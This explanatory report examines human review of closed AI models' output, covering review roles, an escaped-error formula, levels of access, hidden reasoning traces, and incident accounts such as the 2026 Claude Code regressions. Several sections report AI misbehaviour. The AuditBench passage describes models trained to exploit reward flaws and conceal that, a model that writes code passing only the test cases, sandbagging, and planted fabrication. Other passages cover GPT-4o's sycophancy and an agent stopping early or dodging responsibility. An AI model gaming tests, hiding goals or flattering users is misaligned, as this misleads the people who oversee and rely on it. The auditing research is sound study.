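# Human review of output from closed AI models: catching errors with fewer reviewers

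## What does a reviewer of AI output do, and what is a closed model?

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced and has the power to correct or stop it. Hospitals use it for clinical notes, lawyers for court filings, software companies for code, and public bodies for decisions about individuals. It is one part of what researchers and regulators call human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper considers oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, and by that standard a reviewer's signature is not enough by itself.

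Much of the output that people now review comes from models they cannot examine. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Its developer sets these weights during training. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service.

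### A clinic that drafts its letters with a hosted model

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinics usually use AI to write up consultations. A microphone records the conversation, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and a language model drafts a note from the transcript. The clinician then reviews the draft and approves it for the patient's record. The same recording can also be used to produce a referral or a letter to the patient.

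If the model behind the product is closed and runs on its developer's computers, the clinic has black-box access, meaning staff can only send inputs and see outputs. They may not even know which model they are using. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial products of this kind, known as AI scribes. They could not get a version identifier for any of them, so they could date their results but not say which version had produced them.

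Engineers call the software between the clinic and the model the harness. It consists of the standing instructions, memory handling and tools around the model. In the clinic it would include the letter template and the code that does, or doesn't, pass along the patient's existing record. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* argues for evaluating the model and harness together, because a strong model can do badly in a poor harness and a more modest one can do dependable work in a good one. The scribe results support this. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes, but they had given the products no patient record. The rate falls to 24.8% if we exclude invented identities and dates, which a record would have filled in. So about a fifth of the failing notes failed only on details that other software could have supplied.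 A clinician who spots a wrong name in a letter can't tell from the letter whether the model or the harness was at fault.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A reviewer might hope this text, called the reasoning trace, will show how an error arose, but closed services restrict access to it. *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes. On the newest models, they get an empty field unless they request one.

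A clinic that ran an open-weight model on its own machines could keep one version for as long as it liked and read the full trace. It would also have white-box access, so a specialist could inspect and alter the model's weights and internal activity. But the clinic might still know very little about how the developer built the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports on an index that scores 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about topics such as training data and risks. The average score was 40 out of 100, and three of the most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, were among the opaque companies.

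### Four jobs that go by the name of human review

Hopkins, who has a background in operational risk, complains in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* that the phrase "human review" establishes only that somebody was involved. The phrase covers at least four jobs.

The clinician who reads every letter before it goes out is approving outputs one at a time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate, since no output takes effect without the person's act. It is the strongest position a reviewer can hold, but it takes time. In the simulations that O'Kane and colleagues review, clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft note. A mandatory sign-off is still a gate on Baum and Laux's definition however routine it becomes, so the definition covers both careful readers and people clicking through a queue. The Information Commissioner's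 Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated score, and who may not be meaningfully involved in the decision. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the ICO's draft guidance, the reviewer must see the decision while it can still change, be able to alter it, take account of the relevant data, and have enough training to understand the system's limits.

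Reviewing a sample of outputs takes less work than reviewing every output, and it happens after the outputs have gone into use. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read logs of students' chats with an AI system and comment on its answers. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger example. During a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in California, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, or 4.7%, for errors and their severity. Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds. Sampling comes too late for a student who has already read a wrong answer, but it shows the organisation how often drafts go wrong, so that it can change the template, the vendor or the instructions. Above all, the sample needs to resemble the whole. The Davis physicians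 were volunteers, and most of them rated fewer notes than the project team had requested, which the team acknowledges may have biased the result.

An appeal starts with the person affected by the decision. The reviewer reopens a single case and needs authority to overturn the outcome, some independence from whoever made the decision, and a record of what happened. ICO's *Human review* guidance tells organisations to log reviewers' decisions, with the reasons for any override, and to have a process for re-reviewing or reversing those decisions. Appeals miss errors that nobody outside the organisation notices, so a patient who never learns that a letter left out a symptom will not contest it.

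The remaining job is to watch an agent while it acts. An agent is a model that plans and carries out a task in steps, using tools such as email or a file system, and its mistakes can take effect before anyone reads a finished product. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes two ways to keep a person in control. Users can require approval for some kinds of action, such as sending an invitation, and let the agent do others freely, such as reading a calendar. Or they can approve a whole plan at the start and interrupt later if something looks wrong. Anthropic introduced plan approval because a task may involve dozens of actions, and users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action in a long task impossible by construction. That is too strong for short tasks, where people do approve single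 steps, but it is fair for an agent that works for hours. The person watching then needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones, and a way to stop the agent in time. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, that person is often the user who set the task, and so has their own work to finish.

### Errors on the page and errors off it

Time and authority do little to help a reviewer who has nothing to check the output against. How much this matters depends on the kind of error.

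Some errors are visible to anyone with the right training. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared AI drafts with the versions that clinicians filed at a Californian medical centre. One draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, which the clinician changed to 500 mg. A clinician can see that "one pump" is wrong without opening another document, but can't necessarily supply the right dose. Most edits in the study were factual, with 40.0% touching tests, procedures or orders and 27.3% touching medication. Only 7.2% concerned language and style. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study doesn't measure the errors they overlooked.

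Other errors look exactly like correct text. An invented legal citation has a plausible case name, a court and a year. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to look it up, as the researcher Damien Charlotin says in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Charlotin's public database of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material held more than 2,000 by November 2026, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Invented references also appear in scientific papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, went through every paper from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 that cited at least one work that does not exist. Peer reviewers had passed them all, probably because few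 reviewers look up each reference.

Hopkins describes a case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and then contacted the transcriber, who had not certified the documents. Reading the filed version more closely would not have revealed these problems.

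Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing, with no suspicious sentence to look up. In the UC Davis sample, omissions were the most common problem, affecting 18% of drafts, compared with 11.5% for invented content. Unlike many reviewers, those physicians had been in the room, and they typically rated the draft about four hours after the visit. A colleague who checks the same draft a month later needs the recording or the transcript. Products differ in how long they keep either, and O'Kane and colleagues note that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion may protect a patient's privacy, but it also destroys the evidence that would reveal an omission.

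### Counting the errors that get through

Three terms are useful for comparing these arrangements. Coverage is the share of outputs that reviewers check. The detection rate is the share of errors in those outputs that reviewers catch. An escaped error is one that takes effect after passing review or without being reviewed.

Suppose an organisation produces N outputs, of which a share e contain an error. That makes N × e errors. If reviewers look at a share c of the outputs and catch a share d of the errors in them, they remove N × e × c × d. What remains is

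escaped errors = N × e × (1 − c × d)

If 5% of 1,000 letters are wrong, there are 50 errors. Clinicians review every letter (c = 1) and catch 60% of the errors (d = 0.6), so they remove 30 and 20 remain. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) uses the formula above, with coverage fixed at 1, for submissions to patent offices, courts and journals.

Only a review that comes before an output takes effect can prevent an escape, so checking last month's letters does not increase c, though it helps the organisation estimate e. The formula treats reviewed and unreviewed outputs as equally likely to contain errors, so an organisation that sends its riskiest outputs to reviewers will do better than the formula predicts.

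It also assumes that an error caught in review won't reach the final document. Hopkins describes *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida appeal in which an AI draft cited invented cases. The lawyer said he found and removed them and prepared a clean version, but the court received the uncorrected draft. The Straits Times reports a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotes in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it, and the judge found seven more quotes that were false or misrepresented.

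The error rate depends on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues used AI models to judge candidate errors in the scribes' notes. When they replaced a strict instruction with a lenient one and changed nothing else, the share of candidates that the judging model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Human practice doesn't provide a firmer standard. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions, but when six physicians wrote notes by hand for the same cases, 58% of those notes left out the same item. A figure for e therefore means little without the standard used to measure it, and e counts trivial and dangerous errors equally.

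Finally, c and d draw on the same reviewer hours. At 4.5 minutes each, 1,000 drafts take 75 hours. Naito points out that when the work exceeds the hours available, reviewers either leave some outputs unread or read each one less thoroughly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, relates reading time to detection with a curve from the mathematics of search, d = 1 − e^(−t/κ), where t is the minutes spent, κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, and this e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With κ at five minutes, a reviewer reaches 60% detection after about 4.6 minutes and only 37% in half that time. The curve is an assumption, not a measurement of real reviewers. It also implies that a reviewer with enough time will find any error, which cannot be right for an invented citation if the reviewer has no database to search.

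Three claims about reviewing closed models need separate tests, because each concerns a different part of the formula and any one could be true without the others. The first is that closed models hinder debugging, because people who cannot see what caused an error struggle to stop it recurring, which keeps e higher than it need be. The second is that people miss AI errors, so that d falls well short of 1, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking. This could be just as true of open-weight models, because a clinician who overlooks a missing allergy would do so whether the model was open or closed. The third is that fewer reviewers let more errors through, because a heavier review load (more output for each reviewer to check in a given time) lowers c, d or both.

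## What does a closed model hide from people looking for its errors?

Suppose an AI scribe drafts a letter giving a drug dose as 50 mg when the doctor said 500, and the reviewer corrects it. Whoever maintains the system wants to know the cause so that later letters don't repeat the error. The speech recogniser may have transcribed the dose incorrectly. The language model may have changed the dose despite a correct transcript, or followed an instruction about how to write numbers. Or the provider may have changed something the week before. The transcript shows whether the speech recogniser made the error, but checking the other explanations requires information that the model's developer or the scribe's vendor may not share.

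### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access to a model into levels by what a tester can see and do. They write about outside auditors, but the same levels apply to anyone tracing an error.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error |
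| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as token probabilities | Searches for failures that use this information as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Runs any procedure on the model but can't copy its weights | Study of internal activity, further training, attacks that use the model's internals |
| White-box | The whole model, weights included | All of the above, plus copying |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to the data or to a development decision |

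Outside-the-box access, such as access to a developer's training records, is independent of the other levels. A person can have it without being able to run the model, or have the weights and know nothing about the training data.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in late 2026

Both companies keep the weights of their strongest models private. An engineer with white-box access could record the model's internal activity as it processed the transcript, alter part of that activity, and check whether the model still gave the wrong dose. The engineer could also compute gradients, which measure how small changes to the input or weights would change the output. A program can use gradients to search efficiently for other inputs that cause the same failure. A customer of a closed service can only vary the recording and check the output.

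The reasoning trace is the obvious place to look for the missing zero. If the trace has "500 mg" and the letter has "50 mg", the model made the error while writing the letter. If the trace already has "50 mg", the model misread the transcript. Anthropic's customers can't rely on this check, because they see at most another model's summary, which may drop the figure. The service returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, and customers send it back with their next request so that the model can continue its work. They pay for all of the reasoning, including what they can't read. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent saves to disk and finding a 600-character signature with no text. On several current models, asking for the reasoning in the answer instead may be refused.

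OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes much the same arrangement, in which OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. Requests for a summary can also fail. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent confirmed that one summary setting was returning nothing on several models.

AI companies choose to hide the trace, and Anthropic started doing so fairly recently. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while Claude 4 models return summaries. Ronacher, a software developer, points out that traces are ordinary text, which software separates from the final answer. OpenAI's open-weight models output their full traces, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process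 them but says its hosted models won't offer them for now. Even a full trace would be imperfect evidence, since the same model writes it and may leave out what produced the error.

Token probabilities give a different kind of clue. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software then picks one. If "50" and "500" had nearly equal probabilities, the engineer would know the model was close to guessing and could send similar cases to a reviewer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't provide these probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to stop requesting them whenever reasoning is on, and Astra's reasoning can't be turned off. Smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna let customers turn it off.

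Astra also rejects custom values for temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is, so reviewers can't lower it to make an error easier to reproduce. Anthropic's newest models reject custom values too, and the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects the setting on every model.

Training data could show whether the model learned a wrong dose from a bad source, or whether a good test score came from questions that were in the training data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the full report on the index described earlier, found that none of the 13 developers adequately reports how far its training data overlaps with its tests. A hospital comparing two models by their published scores therefore can't rule out that one of them was trained on some of the test questions.

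Standing instructions can come from the clinic, the scribe's vendor and the model's provider. The clinic can at least check its own. OpenAI strongly recommends that customers audit the instruction files their model can read, because Astra is more sensitive to them than earlier models were. It also suggests telling the model to name the file and quote the line that made it pause or change course. This kind of debugging doesn't require access to the model's weights. The provider's contribution is harder to examine, and it is growing. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists healthcare configurations released on 24 November, which pair a model with a harness for clinical questions and search a dedicated index of medical sources. If one of them gives a wrong answer, the fault could be in the model, the harness or the index, none of which the customer built.

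Casper and colleagues note that black-box testers can't study some components, such as input and output filters, separately from the model. According to an October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, classifiers that look for biological and cyber misuse run while GPT-5.6 models write, and they sometimes block or delay legitimate work.

Finally, the service can change. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with a bug in how the service encoded images, which made both models worse at understanding them. It fixed the bug three days later and recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations. Any tests on scanned forms during those three days measured the bug along with the model. OpenAI announced this fix, but customers can't check for changes that a provider doesn't announce. The 2026 faults in Anthropic's Claude Code, which the next section covers,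 also began on the provider's side. Providers also change models routinely. OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" always points to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI replaced the model behind that name in August, October and November. It advises customers to use other models in production, but a small vendor may not follow the advice, and the clinic may never learn which name its vendor uses.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

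Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing, in which testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, is not enough to find its errors. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers must guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. They miss rare failures, including backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular phrase or pattern appears. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Casper and colleagues also say that methods for explaining a model's behaviour from its outputs alone are often unreliable, and that studying its internals allows more precise debugging.

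Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which they think has advantages that deeper access lacks. If an auditor submits a job application and the system rejects it, the system definitely produced that rejection. Evidence from training data or source code is less conclusive, because someone still has to show that it affected the system's behaviour. A black-box test also works on any model, however it was built, so auditors can apply one standard to many systems and keep using it after an update. Black-box testing costs less, which makes frequent testing practical, and it can cover situations that haven't yet arisen.

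Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box audits can't reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that they may not supply the evidence someone needs to seek a legal remedy. For those purposes, Cen and Alur would add other information, such as token probabilities. They doubt that auditors often need to see the entire development process, because a procedure that has to work across many systems can't be tailored to the details of each one.

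The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they emphasise different tasks. To find out whether a scribe leaves out allergies, a hospital can record a hundred staged consultations that mention one and count the letters that don't. It doesn't need the model's weights to do this, and Cen and Alur's case for black-box testing is persuasive for this task. But if six letters omit the allergy, the hospital can't tell from the count why they did, or what other failures it didn't think to stage. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on both points. A hospital is also in a weaker position than the auditor in either paper, because an auditor can arrange to test a known version, while the hospital may not know when the version changes.

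According to Cen and Alur, developers limit access to protect trade secrets and to avoid the security and privacy risks of opening up models and datasets. Anthropic says that summarising the reasoning prevents misuse, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing reasoning only in summary, but neither explains the danger in detail. Theft is a serious concern with weights, because whoever copies them has the model, but an auditor can study a model without being able to copy it. Casper and colleagues propose running audits through restricted interfaces or in secure rooms, backed by contracts. These measures would address the risk of theft, but they would do less for a company that doesn't want outsiders to learn how its model works at all, and few ordinary customers could afford them.

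### Searches for planted flaws

The most direct way to measure the value of access to a model is to plant a flaw in it and see who finds the flaw. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human investigators found the objective. This is weak evidence about access, because skill and luck could explain the results of only four teams, and investigators who have learned the answer can't repeat the test. *AuditBench* also describes a second auditing game from 2025, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

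Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent to make the experiment repeatable. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and produced 56 versions of it, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one made up citations when a user asked for sources on AI safety, and another agreed with users who were wrong. The researchers then trained every version not to confess to its planted behaviour. The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version at length and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

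The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. It did best with three black-box tools that sent the model many unusual prompts written by a second AI model. One had the model continue raw text outside the chat format (58.0%). Another had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%). The third, called prefilling, supplied the opening words of the model's answer (51.6%).

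The tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on versions with tougher training against confession. The worst tool pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty. With it, the model often confessed to misbehaviour it did not have, the agent followed false leads, and overall success fell to 22.3%.

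These results suggest that access to weights alone won't make errors easy to find. But they are less reassuring about closed services than they seem, because the study's "black-box" tools need access that many customers don't have. Anthropic has rejected prefilled answers on every model since Claude 4.6, and the other two successful tools work only outside the normal chat format. A customer who can only chat has access closer to that of the agent that scored 35.5%, and a clinician using a finished scribe product usually can't even change its instructions.

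The study also has limits as evidence about ordinary mistakes. The researchers planted each behaviour in versions of a single base model, and planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. They did not test access to training data. They expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was well behind the strongest models by late 2026.

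The experiment does show why weights are not a readable explanation. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion of them, and no single number stands for a drug dose or a rule about citations. Researchers instead record the model's activity as it runs and translate it with another tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity into features that people can try to label. One version of the model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder found a useful clue, features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still failed to work out the flaw and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of such tools too long and noisy to use directly. They had to filter it in several stages, and few hospitals or law firms employ anyone who could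 do that.

### Open weights and disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers outside-the-box information, along with some facts about the models themselves. Wan and colleagues award one point for each of 100 items a developer discloses: 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. For the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, partly with an AI agent. Two people scored every item independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and each company could then contest its scores. The edition covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, so it predates the models now in use.

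The average score in 2025 was 40.69, which the paper's abstract gives as 40 and the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives as 41. That is about 17 points below the 2024 average of 58. Some of the fall may reflect changes to the test rather than greater secrecy. The researchers kept only nine items unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, made several of the rest stricter, and scored a different set of companies. But companies also seem to have become less open. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and some companies stopped publishing facts they had disclosed the year before. AI21 Labs, for instance, reported the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

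Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, all scored on closed models, earned no points on the items about basic model information, such as the model's size and architecture. On the 34 items about data, computing power and other resources, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three points each, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

As a group, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones in all three parts of the index. The published scores average about 50 for the open-weight developers and 35 for the closed ones. Much of that gap comes from IBM, whose 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Without IBM, the open-weight average drops to about 39. Writer finished in the top three with closed weights, so a closed developer can still disclose a good deal.

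DeepSeek and Alibaba have the opposite combination. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the models the index assessed, yet the companies scored only 32 and 26. If a clinic ran DeepSeek-R1 on its own machines, staff could see the token probabilities as well as the full reasoning, which would help them trace the missing zero. But if the clinic had chosen the model for its score on a medical exam, it still couldn't tell whether the exam questions had been in the training data.

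## How are faults in a hosted model found and fixed?

In March and April 2026, developers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. They said it repeated itself, ignored instructions and changed files without reading them first. They couldn't tell whether the cause was the model, the harness, Anthropic's servers or their own expectations. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* described a theory that users had simply grown used to a tool that once felt magical and were now noticing its flaws.

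In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic confirmed the faults and attributed them to three changes it had made to the harness. The changes did not affect the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude.

### Three changes in seven weeks

Claude Code has an effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts. More reasoning usually produces better work, but it takes longer and uses a customer's allowance faster. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change, and Anthropic later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic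 restored the higher default on 7 April and called the change the wrong tradeoff.

On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code, which sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request so that the model can see why it made its edits. Anthropic's servers also store recent input for a while, which makes follow-up requests cheaper. After an hour's break the stored copy has expired, so Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, to make resuming faster. Instead, the software deleted it again with every request for the rest of the session, and the model kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Anthropic believes the repeated deletions also stopped the servers from reusing stored input, which would explain why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

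The last change came on 16 April, alongside a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Anthropic added a standing instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the standing instructions to measure the effect of each one. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

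### Why Anthropic didn't see the faults sooner

Each change affected different people at different times. The March default would not have affected a developer who had explicitly chosen high effort, and the bug would not have affected one who never left a session idle for an hour. Two developers in early April could therefore disagree about whether anything was wrong, even if both were right about their own sessions. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

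Many Anthropic staff were also running test builds of Claude Code instead of the public version. Even in the public version, an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions. A separate experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug even harder to reproduce. The bug also needed an hour's break to appear, so a test that starts a fresh session and runs straight through would never trigger it.

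The faulty code got past several human reviews, automated reviews, tests of individual parts, tests of the whole program, automated verification and daily use by staff. Anthropic then needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Its reviewers could read the source code and had the model itself, so secrecy explains neither the missed bug nor the slow diagnosis. The bug arose from the interaction between the part of Claude Code that manages the conversation, the interface to the model, and the reasoning feature. The change was supposed to delete old reasoning, so a reviewer had to notice that the deletion never stopped.

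Anthropic later ran its AI code reviewer on the pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that had introduced the bug. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms either model raised. Opus 4.7 also wasn't publicly available when the bug shipped on 26 March. The repository access may be the more useful detail, because a reviewer who sees only part of the code can't follow an interaction between several systems. Anthropic is now adding support for extra repositories to its review tool.

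### What a customer could learn from its own logs

In early April a GitHub user posted a long analysis of Claude Code's decline. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that the account belongs to Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) appears to be the same text. Claude wrote it from a developer's logs of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls (single actions, such as reading or editing a file) between 30 January and 1 April.

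Local logs record what an agent does, so some of the analysis needed no access to the model:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

The length of the model's reasoning was harder to establish because Claude Code began hiding the reasoning text on 5 March and hid all of it from 12 March. Each block still came with an encrypted signature, and in 7,146 blocks that had both, the length of the signature closely tracked the length of the text (a correlation of 0.971, where 1 is perfect). benvanik estimated from the signatures that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March. Claude 4 models return summaries of their reasoning, so even the visible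 text was probably a summary, and these figures may not describe the reasoning itself.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed this part of the analysis, saying it probably misread some of the data because Anthropic had hidden the reasoning without reducing it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). But hiding the text in March can't explain a fall that the logs show in February.

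There are other reasons to be careful with the numbers. The percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the early period, against nearly 15,000 in the later one. In early March the developer went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, spread over ten projects. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so some of the early sessions may have used an older model. The most striking figure in the analysis is that a script that caught the model stopping early or dodging responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This figure is also one of the weakest, because the developer wrote the script in response to that behaviour.

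Anthropic confirmed in its April account that it had lowered the default effort and that a bug had discarded reasoning, but it did not confirm the analysis as a whole. The dates fit the three causes less well than InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) suggests in describing the reported symptoms as closely aligned with them. The logs end on 1 April, two weeks before the instruction to be brief, and overlap with the bug for only a week. The number of files read for each edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes.

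Adaptive thinking, a feature introduced with Opus 4.6 that varies how much the model reasons at each turn, may have caused the earlier decline, in February. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, examined five sessions from another dissatisfied user, all run at high effort. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up facts, such as a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. The user did so and soon reported similar failures. Anthropic's April account doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so the February decline still has no public explanation.

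In that exchange, the user could prove the answers were false, but it took someone at Anthropic to establish that the model had skipped its reasoning on exactly those turns. Customers could not check Anthropic's motives either. Many suspected it was saving computing power, which Anthropic denied when Axios asked. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company's early messages had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Yet Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible.

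### Earlier faults in hosted models

People have worried about unannounced changes since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released three months apart and found large differences on some tasks. Two cases from 2025 show that faults in a hosted service can also arise outside the harness.

Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice from Anthropic that some requests to Opus 4.1 received worse answers for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August 2025, after an update to the software that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that a server misconfiguration sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An English question could produce an answer with a Thai word in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

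Two other server bugs overlapped with this one. One sent some requests for a different model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between machines. Again, some users had serious trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read users' conversations, so they could not freely examine the failures users reported.

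The fault at OpenAI in April 2025 was in the model itself. An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The update did well in standard tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The problem was clear by 27 April, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

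OpenAI recovered much faster than Anthropic did in 2026 because it had a single recent update to suspect and an earlier model to return to, and because the change in tone was obvious to ordinary users. It is much harder to notice that a coding agent is reading slightly fewer files before each edit.

### What customers can do

Customers can start by keeping constant everything the provider lets them control, which includes naming a dated model version where one exists and setting the effort level explicitly instead of accepting the default. Setting the effort level would have avoided the change of 4 March, and staying on an older release of Claude Code would probably have avoided the deletion bug. But naming a version keeps only the model constant. As Willison notes, Anthropic has said that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Customers who named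 Opus 4.1 in August 2025 still got corrupted answers, because the fault was in the servers.

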